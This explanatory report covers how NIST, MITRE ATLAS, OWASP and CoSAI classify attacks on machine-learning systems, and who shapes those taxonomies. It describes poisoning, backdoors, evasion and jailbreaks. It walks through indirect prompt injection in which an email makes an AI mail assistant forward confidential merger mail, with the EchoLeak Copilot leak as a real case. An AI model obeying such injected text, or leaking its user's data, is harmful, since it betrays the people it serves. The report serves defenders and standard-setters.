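# Shared taxonomies and guidelines for defending machine-learning systems against attack

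## What is adversarial machine learning, and why would two professions need a common vocabulary?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data and respond to inputs, and of defences against those attacks. The rules of a spam filter or chatbot come from training rather than directly from a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs fit a body of examples. An attacker can therefore target the examples, weights or inputs as well as the surrounding code. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

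Machine-learning researchers study these attacks as properties of models. Cybersecurity practitioners have to protect the products that contain the models, and they have decades of practice in describing, scoring and repairing flaws. The two professions often use different words for the same event. Shared taxonomies and guidelines are an attempt to give them a common vocabulary.

### A flaw with no line to patch

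SQL injection is the classic flaw in web software. An attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field meant for a name, the program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. The long-standing fix is to use "parameterised queries", which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately so that the text is never executed. A programmer can remove the flaw by finding the faulty line and replacing it.

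Language models enforce no such boundary between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the developer's instructions and any outside text reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token. Developers can train the model to favour their own instructions or mark off the outside text, and both lower the odds of a successful attack. But David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. Vassilev and colleagues liken the two flaws because data and instructions share a channel in both. The comparison is fair about the cause but misleading about the fix, and David C reports that it misleads many security professionals with a background in web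 applications.

Older kinds of model have the same trouble. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no one has a formal security proof for the learning algorithms in wide use, so the case for most defences is that they seem to work. They often stop working; for example, one pair of researchers got past ten published methods of detecting manipulated inputs, and another team defeated thirteen defences. In an early study of how people disclose such flaws, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded that a patch for a machine-learning system often fixes only part of the flaw, and that it costs money or reduces performance. Where a system adapts to each user, one person's copy may have a weakness that no other copy has.

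Some in the industry doubt that "vulnerability" is the right word for any of this. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, should generally describe applications and frameworks, not models. On this view, the vulnerabilities are in the surrounding code, and a model's tendency to memorise its training data is just a statistical property. This view has some merit, because a catalogue entry is most useful when it leads to a fix. But a company whose assistant leaks its email has a problem even if no one can identify a bug.

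### The basic attacks

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the textbook version, the attacker solves an optimisation problem: for an input *x*, a classifier *f* and a chosen wrong answer *t*, find the smallest change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate which direction to change each pixel. In the best-known physical example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs so that a sign classifier misread them. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial pages, whose makers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

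Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model later misbehaves. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter to let later messages through. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning. For example, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained model then assigns any image with the patch to that class but classifies other images normally.

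Privacy attacks extract information from a trained model. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data, which matters if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Models fit their training examples unusually well, so in a simple version the attacker measures the model's error on the record and guesses "member" if it is below the average training error. Data extraction recovers the training data itself. Researchers gave language models a single sentence from a *New York Times* article and got back further fragments of the article. Model extraction targets the model itself. One team used crafted queries to work out the width of commercial language models' hidden layers and, up to symmetries, all the weights in one layer.

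Prompt injection is text that makes a language model act against its developer's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user. Researchers used a few fixed requests, such as asking a chatbot to repeat the whole conversation, to recover more than 60% of the developers' hidden instructions for some combinations of model and test set. Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model processes for someone other than the attacker. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

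*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft.

### The security terms

Security professionals sort harm by the property it damages. Confidentiality means only the right people can see the data, integrity means data and behaviour stay as the owner intended, and availability means the system works when its users need it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute for practitioners without AI expertise, uses these properties to explain what each of eleven attack types can do to a system. For example, stickers that make a model misread a road sign damage integrity, and inputs designed to make a model compute for as long as possible damage availability.

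Security analysts call the remaining property "confidentiality", but adversarial-learning researchers call it "privacy" and use the term for stolen model weights as well as exposed personal data. So a researcher can report a "privacy attack" on a bank's fraud detector when no customer's details leaked, and a compliance officer will start looking for affected customers.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do (the "model" here is not a machine-learning model). Researchers usually call an attacker with full knowledge of the system a white-box attacker, and one who can do little more than send queries and look at the answers a black-box attacker. A control is a specific safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can check. A red team is a group that attacks a system with permission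 in order to find its weaknesses.

### One email, two accounts

Suppose a company installs an AI assistant in its mail program. The assistant can search the mailbox, summarise messages and send new ones. An outsider sends an employee a message that includes a few sentences, in invisible text or plain business English, telling the assistant to find the correspondence about the merger and forward it to a given address. The employee never opens the message, but later asks the assistant for a summary of the week's mail. The software fetches the recent messages, including the outsider's, and places them in the model's prompt. The model then calls the send-mail tool, which sends the merger correspondence out of the company from the employee's own account.

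Nobody stole a password, and every program ran as written. Vassilev and colleagues list this kind of forwarding among the known uses of indirect prompt injection. Security practitioners have an older name for the general pattern, in which an outsider tricks a component into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. They call the component a "confused deputy". David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

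The story has a close counterpart in a real product. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak internal data. The data left in a web request rather than a forwarded message, and the victim did not have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft repaired the service on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June, with no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. They call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, which is a little generous. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that also let an email trigger a leak of private data, though the victim had to click a link.

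*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what a machine-learning researcher would record about such an attack. The researchers built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it; 839 people submitted 208,095 distinct prompts. For each attempt, the dataset identifies the target model, the defence in place and the retrieval set-up, meaning how many emails went into the prompt and how the software chose them. The description also covers the attackers' knowledge. Participants knew how the defences worked but not the assistant's hidden instructions or the exact name of its send-mail tool.

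A success rate means very little unless it is clear what counted as an attempt and what counted as success. Of about 371,000 submissions in the contest's first phase, 362,000 reached the model and 180,000 of those escaped detection. Only 7,200 of the undetected ones triggered the tool, and about 3,000 sent the right content to the right address, which is under 1% of the total. Yet when the team later replayed collected attacks on other models, GPT-4o made the unauthorised tool call 58% of the time and GPT-5, a 2025 model, 22.8%. The contest figure includes every failed draft by contestants who were working against live defences, while the replay figures use attacks from the finished collection and measure only whether the model used the tool.

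Despite that detail, the study used a synthetic mailbox, and on most levels the data to be stolen was the single word "confirmation". A company cannot learn from such a study what its own assistant has permission to read, or whether anyone would notice the outgoing mail.

A security analyst starts from those questions. In the Copilot case, the entry point was an email from outside, and the assistant could read whatever mail and files the victim could. The official entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, summarizes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection" that discloses information over a network. It also includes an assessment that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. The field for the affected version contains a dash because Copilot is a hosted service and customers have no version to update. The entry doesn't identify the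 language model involved or give the number of tries an attack needs. It also doesn't show whether a reworded email would have worked the day after the repair, which is the first thing a researcher would ask. The analyst would have just as much trouble using the researcher's 22.8%, because the analyst's form requires a yes or no answer on whether the product is affected.

Sometimes the analyst also lacks the usual evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related email attack on ChatGPT's research agent. The provider's servers sent the request that carried the data, so the logs of the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not show it.

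Even within security, the old categories fit badly. Microsoft rated the severity of the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under command injection. GCVE lists it under a broader injection class, which the standard catalogue of weaknesses defines as a failure to neutralise "special elements", such as the stray quotation mark that makes SQL injection work. One successful email in the LLMail-Inject contest was a friendly note that asked a colleague to send a confirmation and promised pizza and beer in return, and it is hard to identify an element in it that a programmer should have neutralised.

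*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, includes harmonised terminology among its priorities. Participants did not rate it among the ten most important, and they ranked a national deterrence strategy first.

### What each kind of document is for

A taxonomy gives each kind of attack a name and a place among the others. The researcher and the analyst can then both file the email attack under "indirect prompt injection", find each other's work and count cases together. They still have to work out what to do about the attack. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine makes this point with the four questions that security teams traditionally ask when they build a threat model: what the system is, how it could fail, how to respond, and whether the response was good enough. A taxonomy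 of attacks helps with the second question.

An ontology is a machine-readable model of concepts and the relations between them, such as which controls mitigate which attack techniques. Given a description of the company's assistant, a program could use the ontology to list every recorded attack that applies and every safeguard linked to those attacks.

Guidelines are instructions for developers or operators, usually without legal force; NIST describes its own guidance as voluntary. David C's post contains a typical guideline, that an assistant should not have access to privileged tools while it processes email from strangers. A developer can design a system to follow this advice, but an auditor would struggle to test compliance because someone must first decide which tools are privileged.

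A control list breaks the advice into items that an auditor can check one at a time. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the Copilot attack to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which includes "least privilege", the rule that a component gets only the access its job requires. An auditor can check this by comparing the assistant's permissions with its duties. Such checks don't establish whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Copilot already had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links and a restriction on which web domains its answers could load from, but the email got past all three.

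## Who writes the shared taxonomies, and how did the two professions come to work together?

The early classifications of attacks on machine learning came out of research on spam filters and intrusion detectors. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) described several years of work on breaking such systems, much of it at Berkeley, in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published at a workshop on AI and security. There was little gap between the two professions then, because the people studying the attacks were security researchers who used statistics.

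They sorted attacks along three axes. Influence separates attackers who can alter the training data ("causative" attacks) from those who can only send inputs to a finished model and study its answers ("exploratory" attacks). Security violation is the kind of damage, which can be to integrity, availability or privacy, though an earlier version of the scheme did not include privacy. An attack on availability here causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Specificity ranges from attacks on a single chosen item to attacks on any item.

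The axes are based on a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*. The attacker, who may know *H*, chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the data that the model later classifies. *H* then produces a classifier *f* from the corrupted training data, and the score depends on where *f*(*x*) differs from the true label *y*. In an exploratory attack, the attacker uses only the second procedure.

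For example, they attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends messages containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and filters out legitimate mail, so the user turns it off and sees the advertisements. This is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. A business owner could make the attack targeted by instead filling the messages with words likely to appear in a rival's incoming orders. In another experiment, the team poisoned a detector of abnormal network traffic so that it would miss a later attempt to flood a service. They added junk traffic to the training data and increased it by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% a week, the detector's miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks.

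The three axes are still in use, though they are not always restated accurately. Huang and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that produces false negatives, such as a spam message that the filter lets through. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) restate the scheme in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, but they associate integrity attacks with false positives, which reverses the meaning.

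### Two complaints from 2018

The gap opened with deep learning. Researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to see could fool a neural network, and a large literature on defences followed. Most of it had little connection to the older work on spam and malware.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised this literature from within the field; four of the five worked at Google Brain, Google's machine-learning laboratory. They cited some seventy papers that treated resistance to small changes as a matter of security, and argued that most defence papers had studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. One of their counterexamples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible,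 because the audience wants to see the fight and will put up with heavy cropping or a video of somebody's television.

As a remedy, they wanted researchers to state the rules of the game: what the attacker wants and knows, who moves first, and what the attacker may submit. They proposed a scale for the last of these, from changes no human could detect, through inputs that only have to look unsuspicious, to any input at all. They thought clearer rules might have prevented the cycle in which detection methods were published and then broken. These rules amount to a threat model, which security analysts had been writing for years.

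The other complaint came from a wider group. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a workshop in Oxford that brought together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and other fields. They called for learning "from and with the cybersecurity community" and suggested borrowing red teams, confidential reporting of vulnerabilities and standard security tools. Most of their report concerns people who use AI to do harm, and only a small part covers attacks on AI systems. Hyrum Anderson, one of its 26 authors, was then at the security firm Endgame. He later contributed to Microsoft and MITRE's catalogue of attacks and to NIST's current report, and he is one of a few people whose moves between employers account for a fair amount of this history.

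### Two lists in two weeks

Two institutions published taxonomies within a fortnight of each other in the autumn of 2019. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) wrote one of them, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, at Microsoft and Harvard for software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. These readers could not keep up with the more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks that had appeared in two years. The taxonomy lists eleven deliberate attacks and six accidental failures, such as a system that does well in testing and badly in new surroundings.

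Kumar and colleagues found that in seven of the eleven deliberate attacks they list, the attacker doesn't break the usual rules of access. An attacker can poison a chatbot that learns from its conversations just by chatting with it, or copy a model by querying it as any customer would. In one case they cite, researchers recovered a credit-scoring model with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Laws that define hacking as unauthorised access may not cover such attacks, and Brundage and colleagues had already raised the possibility of adjusting those definitions.

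Microsoft tested the list with its own teams, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. Developers and lawyers kept translating the new attacks into familiar ones such as data theft, so the final version stresses the differences. Microsoft says it then changed its development process to give engineers a threat model to work through before deploying a machine-learning system, and incident responders a scale for rating the flaws.

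The other taxonomy, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), was a NIST draft, but four of its five authors worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The five used keyword searches to find more than a dozen survey papers, including the 2011 one, and merged the common terms into a hierarchy of attacks, defences and consequences. Ten MITRE colleagues and three academics reviewed the draft, and the public had almost seven weeks to comment. NIST never finalised it, and in March 2023 replaced it with a new draft, the forerunner of today's report.

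*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites Microsoft's list alongside the one by Tabassi and colleagues, but the two differ in scope. Microsoft's list covers both attacks and accidental failures. Tabassi and colleagues left out accidental failures, as does the current NIST report.

### The matrix that became ATLAS

A year later Microsoft and MITRE addressed a different audience, security analysts. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a grid of attack techniques. Its layout follows ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks, so that analysts would not have to learn a new framework. Microsoft called the protection of machine learning "an infosec problem", in effect claiming that security professionals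 should be responsible for it.

The two organisations chose the first entries themselves and included only attacks that they judged effective against working products. They also drew on the experience of Microsoft's staff, who had found that attackers usually steal a model as a step towards evading it, and that they combine attacks on the model with ordinary techniques such as phishing. An academic survey of evasion would probably omit both findings.

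MITRE names eleven other organisations that took part: the manufacturers Bosch and Airbus, the technology companies IBM and NVIDIA, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, two security firms, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and university groups in Toronto, Cardiff and Pittsburgh. Participation was lopsided. Of the 36 people on MITRE's list of contributors to the project, 13 worked at Microsoft, five at MITRE, five at the universities and none at PricewaterhouseCoopers. Microsoft and MITRE also planned a feedback workshop for early 2021 with the AI Village, a group connected with the hacker conference DEF CON.

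In June 2021 MITRE relaunched the matrix as a website called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to the release notes (MITRE, 2021), this version had 16 tactics (an attacker's goals at each stage), 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics came directly from ATT&CK, so nearly all of the structure came from the security profession. Many of the techniques came from machine-learning research.

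*ATLAS* also has looser rules of admission than ATT&CK. MITRE limits ATT&CK to what real adversaries have done, excluding hypothetical techniques and laboratory demonstrations. Its description of *ATLAS* allows red-team demonstrations and "the state of the possible from academic research" alongside real-world observations. In 2021 a catalogue limited to known real-world attacks on machine-learning systems would have been short. The looser rule also gives more influence to those who produce the demonstrations, who are now often companies with products or services to sell.

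### How NIST and MITRE make their documents now

NIST's current report, by Vassilev and colleagues, has six authors: a member of NIST's computer security division, an academic from Northeastern University, two employees of the network and security company Cisco, and one person each from the American and British government AI institutes. Most of the entries come from published research, found through a literature review and conversations with experts. There is no formal channel for proposing an entry. Anyone could comment on the draft, and the authors say the comments were essential to improving it. NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the final version. Public money pays for NIST's part, and the outside authors have their own employers.

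ATLAS grows through contributions, and since 2024 much of the new material has come through Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded non-profit research body. The Center has 27 members, according to its *Our Mission*. They propose projects, choose which ones to join and share the cost, and they also pay membership dues, according to the Center's *Get Involved*. The Center reserves a seat on its advisory council for the top tier of members. Non-profit organisations can join only by invitation. Members see the results of each project before the public does. In 2023 the Center's advisers included executives from Bank of America, Citi, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the security firms AttackIQ and CrowdStrike (MITRE Engenuity, 2023).

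Sundar (2025) reports that 16 members supported the first round of Secure AI. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 members for their part in the phase that ended in April 2026: five banks, four security firms, two consultancies, Microsoft, Fujitsu, Siemens, Verizon and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. The project helped MITRE develop or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, ten mitigations and 20 case studies. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases.

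People outside the membership can also propose entries, and Secure AI built a new submission process to make that easier. MITRE appears to make the final choice, but Cunningham and Dotter do not explain how it chooses between submissions or whether outsiders see a draft first. For ATT&CK, MITRE tells contributors that it cannot add every suggestion and prefers common behaviour with clear public references. A monthly schedule leaves little time for public comment of the kind NIST invites, but a new attack can enter the catalogue within weeks.

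### Volunteers and sponsors

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community known for its ranked lists of software risks. Volunteers in its GenAI Security Project write the lists for language models and agents, and other volunteers review them. Companies sponsor the work. OWASP (2026) reports that the project has more than 25,000 members and eight new sponsors, including the application-security company F5 and the start-ups NeuralTrust and Straiker. One of the project's two co-chairs, Steve Wilson, is also an executive at Exabeam, a security vendor.

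The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has the most explicit governance rules of the four. Each sponsoring organisation has one vote on a governing board, which controls the budget and approves official publications. One representative of a technical steering committee sits with the board. The committee has members from the sponsors and appointed seats for academics, non-profits and governments, but it only advises the board. According to CoSAI, anyone who signs a contributor agreement may help to draft documents, and people from outside the sponsoring companies can become maintainers, who review other people's changes. An independent researcher could therefore write most of a CoSAI paper without having a vote on its publication.

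### Do the vendors shape the categories?

At least one vendor has contributed to ATLAS. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, had published its own matrix of attacks on agents, and MITRE worked with the company to adapt 14 techniques and sub-techniques from it. These were the first in ATLAS to deal specifically with agents, and they include planting false memories in an agent and using the agent's own tools to send data out. This account comes from a Zenity blog post that also promotes the company's product.

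Security companies have a commercial interest in these frameworks, because security teams use them to decide what to buy and a company gains when the threat it protects against has an official name. OWASP points out that larger firms have bought five of its former sponsors, including Lakera (now part of Check Point) and Prompt Security (SentinelOne), and presents this as evidence of its frameworks' role "in shaping the AI security market". It also publishes a guide to the products on sale and criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. MITRE's Center has an affiliate programme that gives security companies a "critical head-start" in building the Center's research into their products, according to Help Net Security's *Center for Threat-Informed Defense at MITRE Engenuity launches affiliate program*.

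The categories can still be accurate. The attack that Zenity calls exfiltration through tool invocation is the one in the merger email described earlier, and Vassilev and colleagues also list it, based on published research. Vendors also observe attacks on their customers that academics never see. Cunningham and Dotter similarly argue that the Center's members get "a direct view" of the emerging risk because they adopt AI early.

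The more likely distortion is too much emphasis on attacks that companies can sell defenses against, because those are the attacks they research and contribute. No company has an obvious reason to contribute an attack with a less marketable remedy, such as giving the assistant fewer permissions. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the entries that vendors proposed with the rest, which would require a record of who proposed each entry.

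Of these bodies, NIST has the strongest safeguards. It accepts comments from anyone, may have to release them under freedom-of-information law, and states that naming a product implies no endorsement. CoSAI has its appointed seats, and OWASP relies on peer review and an open licence. These safeguards let outsiders inspect and reuse a finished document, but they don't reveal who argued for an entry. OWASP defends its model on grounds of speed. Wilson credits the project with moving faster than traditional standards bodies, which is fair given that NIST took more than three years to follow its 2019 draft with a successor.

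MITRE presents itself as neutral. Charles Clancy, then head of MITRE Labs, told MITRE's interviewer in 2020 that companies would share data about attacks only through a "trustworthy, neutral party". MITRE has no rival product to promote, and the Center gives its results away. The membership of Secure AI is also a partial check, because the five banks and the hospital operator buy defences and gain nothing from a padded list of threats. Vendors do not have a permanent place either. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, was among the collaborators that ExecutiveBiz listed for the first round but is missing from the latest. This neutrality is between companies, however, and a foreign government might view MITRE differently from an American bank, since AI Business' *Releasing an open framework to make AI more secure* describes it as primarily a US military and intelligence contractor.

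### Who is missing

Academics supply much of the evidence but make few of the decisions. Only one of NIST's six authors works at a university. No university is among the 16 contributors to the latest phase of Secure AI, although ATLAS draws openly on academic research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not contributors either, so the companies that train many of the most widely used models have had no formal part in the project.

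Small companies take part mainly as sellers. Start-ups sponsor OWASP, and a start-up wrote the first agent techniques in ATLAS. A small firm that only uses an AI product is unlikely to join MITRE's Center, which looks for members with "highly sophisticated" security teams and charges them to take part. Such a firm can contribute to CoSAI or OWASP for free if it can spare someone's time.

Contributors come from a narrow but widening range of countries. All six NIST authors belong to American or British institutions or to an American company. The partners in the 2020 matrix came almost entirely from North America and Europe. Secure AI now includes Fujitsu from Japan, Ensign InfoSecurity from Singapore and National Australia Bank, but no organisation headquartered in Africa, Latin America, China or India. OWASP calls its community global and may well reach further. Some countries produce their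 own documents instead. For example, Japan's AI Safety Institute wrote a guide for practitioners.

Machine-learning engineers may be under-represented simply because fewer of them worry about attacks. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about adversarial machine learning was associated with an education in security (p = 0.017) but not with one in machine learning (p = 0.101). The contrast was much less clear for work experience (p = 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning). A sample this small, partly recruited at a cybersecurity conference, can't settle the matter, but the pattern fits the membership lists, where security companies and the security teams of large firms far outnumber groups that build models.

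## How does the NIST taxonomy classify an attack?

In NIST's current report, Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. This scheme resembles the three axes of 2011. The life-cycle stage roughly corresponds to the old "influence" axis, and the attacker's goals correspond to "security violation". Specificity is no longer a separate dimension, but it still appears in names such as "targeted poisoning".

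### The five dimensions

An analyst first identifies the type of system, because predictive and generative AI have separate taxonomies. Predictive systems classify or forecast, and generative systems produce text, images or other content. The same model can do both. A language model is doing predictive work when it sorts customer reviews into happy and angry, so the analyst has to consider the use as well as the technology.

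An attack happens either during training, as with poisoning, or after deployment, as with evasion and most privacy attacks. With generative AI, one organisation may scrape the data, another train a general-purpose "foundation model", and a third build the application, so a company can be harmed by an attack on a stage it took no part in. For example, some publishers distribute training sets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content before anyone downloads it.

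The scheme centers on the attacker's goals. Three match the security properties from the first section: availability breakdown (NISTAML.01), integrity violation (.02) and privacy compromise (.03). In a generative system, privacy also covers any document the model can read. The fourth goal, misuse enablement (.04), applies only to generative AI and means getting around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. In this case the attacker is often a user of the system, and the harm falls on someone else.

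Supply-chain attacks (.05) have the same rank in the index, but the label describes how an attack arrives, not its goal. For example, an attack could arrive inside a model that the victim downloaded, and such a model could serve any of the four goals. Cisco, which employs two of the authors, explains that the diagram of generative attacks omits supply-chain attacks because they are not a violation specific to a model. That would also have been a reason to leave them out of the list of goals.

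Capabilities are the things the attacker can control. Vassilev and colleagues name six for predictive systems. Five are control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code, and access to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction in which the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. In practice, anyone can upload a file to a malware-sharing platform, but antivirus tools then label it as malicious or benign. The four capabilities for generative systems are control of the training data, control of the model, query access and "resource control", which is the ability to change a document, web page or email that the model will read while it works.

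An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box (full knowledge) through grey-box to black-box. A grey-box attacker might know a model's architecture but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and use white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker, who can only send queries, can still use white-box methods by training a substitute model, working out an attack on it, and then trying that attack on the real target. Other black-box methods search for a working input directly, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

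### The numbering and its quirks

Each kind of attack also has a three-digit identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. The index lists 23 identifiers. An incident report can cite the identifier instead of a name that the two professions understand differently. NIST expects the index to make communication more consistent.

The middle digit of an attack's ID is not a reliable guide to the attacker's goal. Prompt injection is NISTAML.018, which suggests an availability attack, but the index lists it under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse because one technique can serve several goals. A user can type a prompt that gets a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions (privacy), an agent to run the attacker's database commands (integrity), or a model to answer a request it would normally refuse (misuse). The access is the same in all three cases, and the wording may be similar.

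Model poisoning, by contrast, has three numbers: .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under the supply chain. Anyone counting incidents by goal should therefore record the goal as well as the attack number.

The numbering also has gaps and inconsistencies. Two numbers for availability attacks through indirect prompt injection, .016 and .017, appear in the text but not in the index. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals, appears in the diagram but has no number. The index entry for .018 is "prompt injection", but the matching section is titled "direct prompting attacks", which is a wider class. The scheme is still usable, but software that relies on the numbers will need some manual corrections.

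### Two attacks, classified

The merger email from the first section and a poisoned image classifier show how the dimensions work together.

| Dimension | Email assistant | Poisoned image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative, used as an agent | Predictive |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, with a second step at deployment |
| Goal | Privacy (.03), by way of an integrity violation (.02) | Integrity (.02) |
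| Capability | Resource control | Control of training data, labels and test inputs |
| Knowledge | Close to black-box | Grey-box |
| Attack identifiers | .015 and .039 | .023 |

In the email case, the outsider controls only one message in the mailbox, so the capability is resource control. The outsider never touches the training data and can't query the assistant. They need to know very little, beyond guessing that the assistant can search and send mail.

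The case needs two identifiers. NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, covers how the instruction reached the assistant. NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources", covers the assistant's forwarding of the mail. The attacker's main goal is to compromise privacy, but the attack also violates integrity because the assistant did something the employee never requested. Vassilev and colleagues allow for attacks that combine the two.

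Small edits to the email would change its classification. If the hidden text told the assistant that it was not permitted to use its search tool, the email would be an availability attack. If the text told the assistant to send the same message to everyone in the address book, the email would be a worm, which Vassilev and colleagues list under integrity. If it told the assistant to coax information out of the employee and pass it on, its number would be .036. These distinctions help an analyst describe the damage but are less useful for preventing the next attack, because one precaution, keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools, would help against most of the variants.

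Suppose the attacker in the first section's patch backdoor can add images to the image classifier's training set and choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues trace this attack to BadNets, a 2017 paper, and note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker has to poison the training set first and later put the patch on the image they want the classifier to get wrong. The attacker's knowledge best fits the grey-box category, because they know part of the training data but don't need the architecture or the weights.

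Changing one assumption changes the number here as well. If someone other than the attacker assigns the labels, the attack is a clean-label backdoor (.021), which typically takes more poisoned images. If the attacker wants the classifier to misclassify one particular image without a patch, it is targeted poisoning (.024). If the aim is to ruin the classifier's performance overall, it is data poisoning under availability (.013). If the attacker supplies a finished model that contains the backdoor, it is supply-chain model poisoning (.051).

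These distinctions matter to a defender. Ordinary performance figures usually expose an availability attack, because accuracy drops sharply, but a backdoored classifier can perform normally until the patch appears in its input. Defenders have methods for reconstructing the patch from the trained model, but most assume that it has a fixed pattern and position, and newer backdoors often have neither.

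### What changed from the 2023 edition

The 2023 edition, published in January 2024, had the same five dimensions but no index of identifiers. Most of the later changes concern generative AI. The goal now called "misuse" was previously called "abuse", and its section appeared under indirect prompt injection. In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Apostol Vassilev explains that the new class covers a wider range of exploits and matches other standards. The class now includes jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and fine-tuning circumvention.

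The 2025 edition also adds sections on agents, benchmarks, and real cases of evasion and poisoning. It drops the section on deserialisation, a flaw in which opening a model file runs code hidden inside it, probably because the flaw belongs to ordinary software security. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues wrote that it "is not possible" to maximise accuracy, robustness, fairness and the other desirable properties at the same time. The 2025 edition softens this to "may not be possible".

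NIST planned in March 2025 to update the report by Vassilev and colleagues every year, but it has missed that schedule. In mid-November 2026, the report's official publication page still listed the March 2025 edition as final and named no successor. The page also carries a June 2025 notice about an error on the first page of the index, which NIST intends to correct in a future revision.

### What the defences cost

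Vassilev and colleagues describe mitigations for each class of attack and usually explain why these fall short. They think three approaches to countering evasion are resilient enough to be promising.

The first is adversarial training. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and train the model on them with the correct labels. This makes the model harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and constantly generating new examples takes a lot of computation.

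Another is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input and returns the class that the model is most likely to choose under that noise. In symbols, it turns a classifier *f* into a new classifier

*g*(*x*) = the class *c* for which P(*f*(*x* + *ε*) = *c*) is largest,

where *ε* is Gaussian noise. The attraction is that researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The proof has two important conditions. It measures size as straight-line distance between the original and the altered input (the ℓ2 norm), and it typically covers only some of the test inputs. The phishing pages mentioned earlier, whose makers cropped and masked images, would probably fall outside it.

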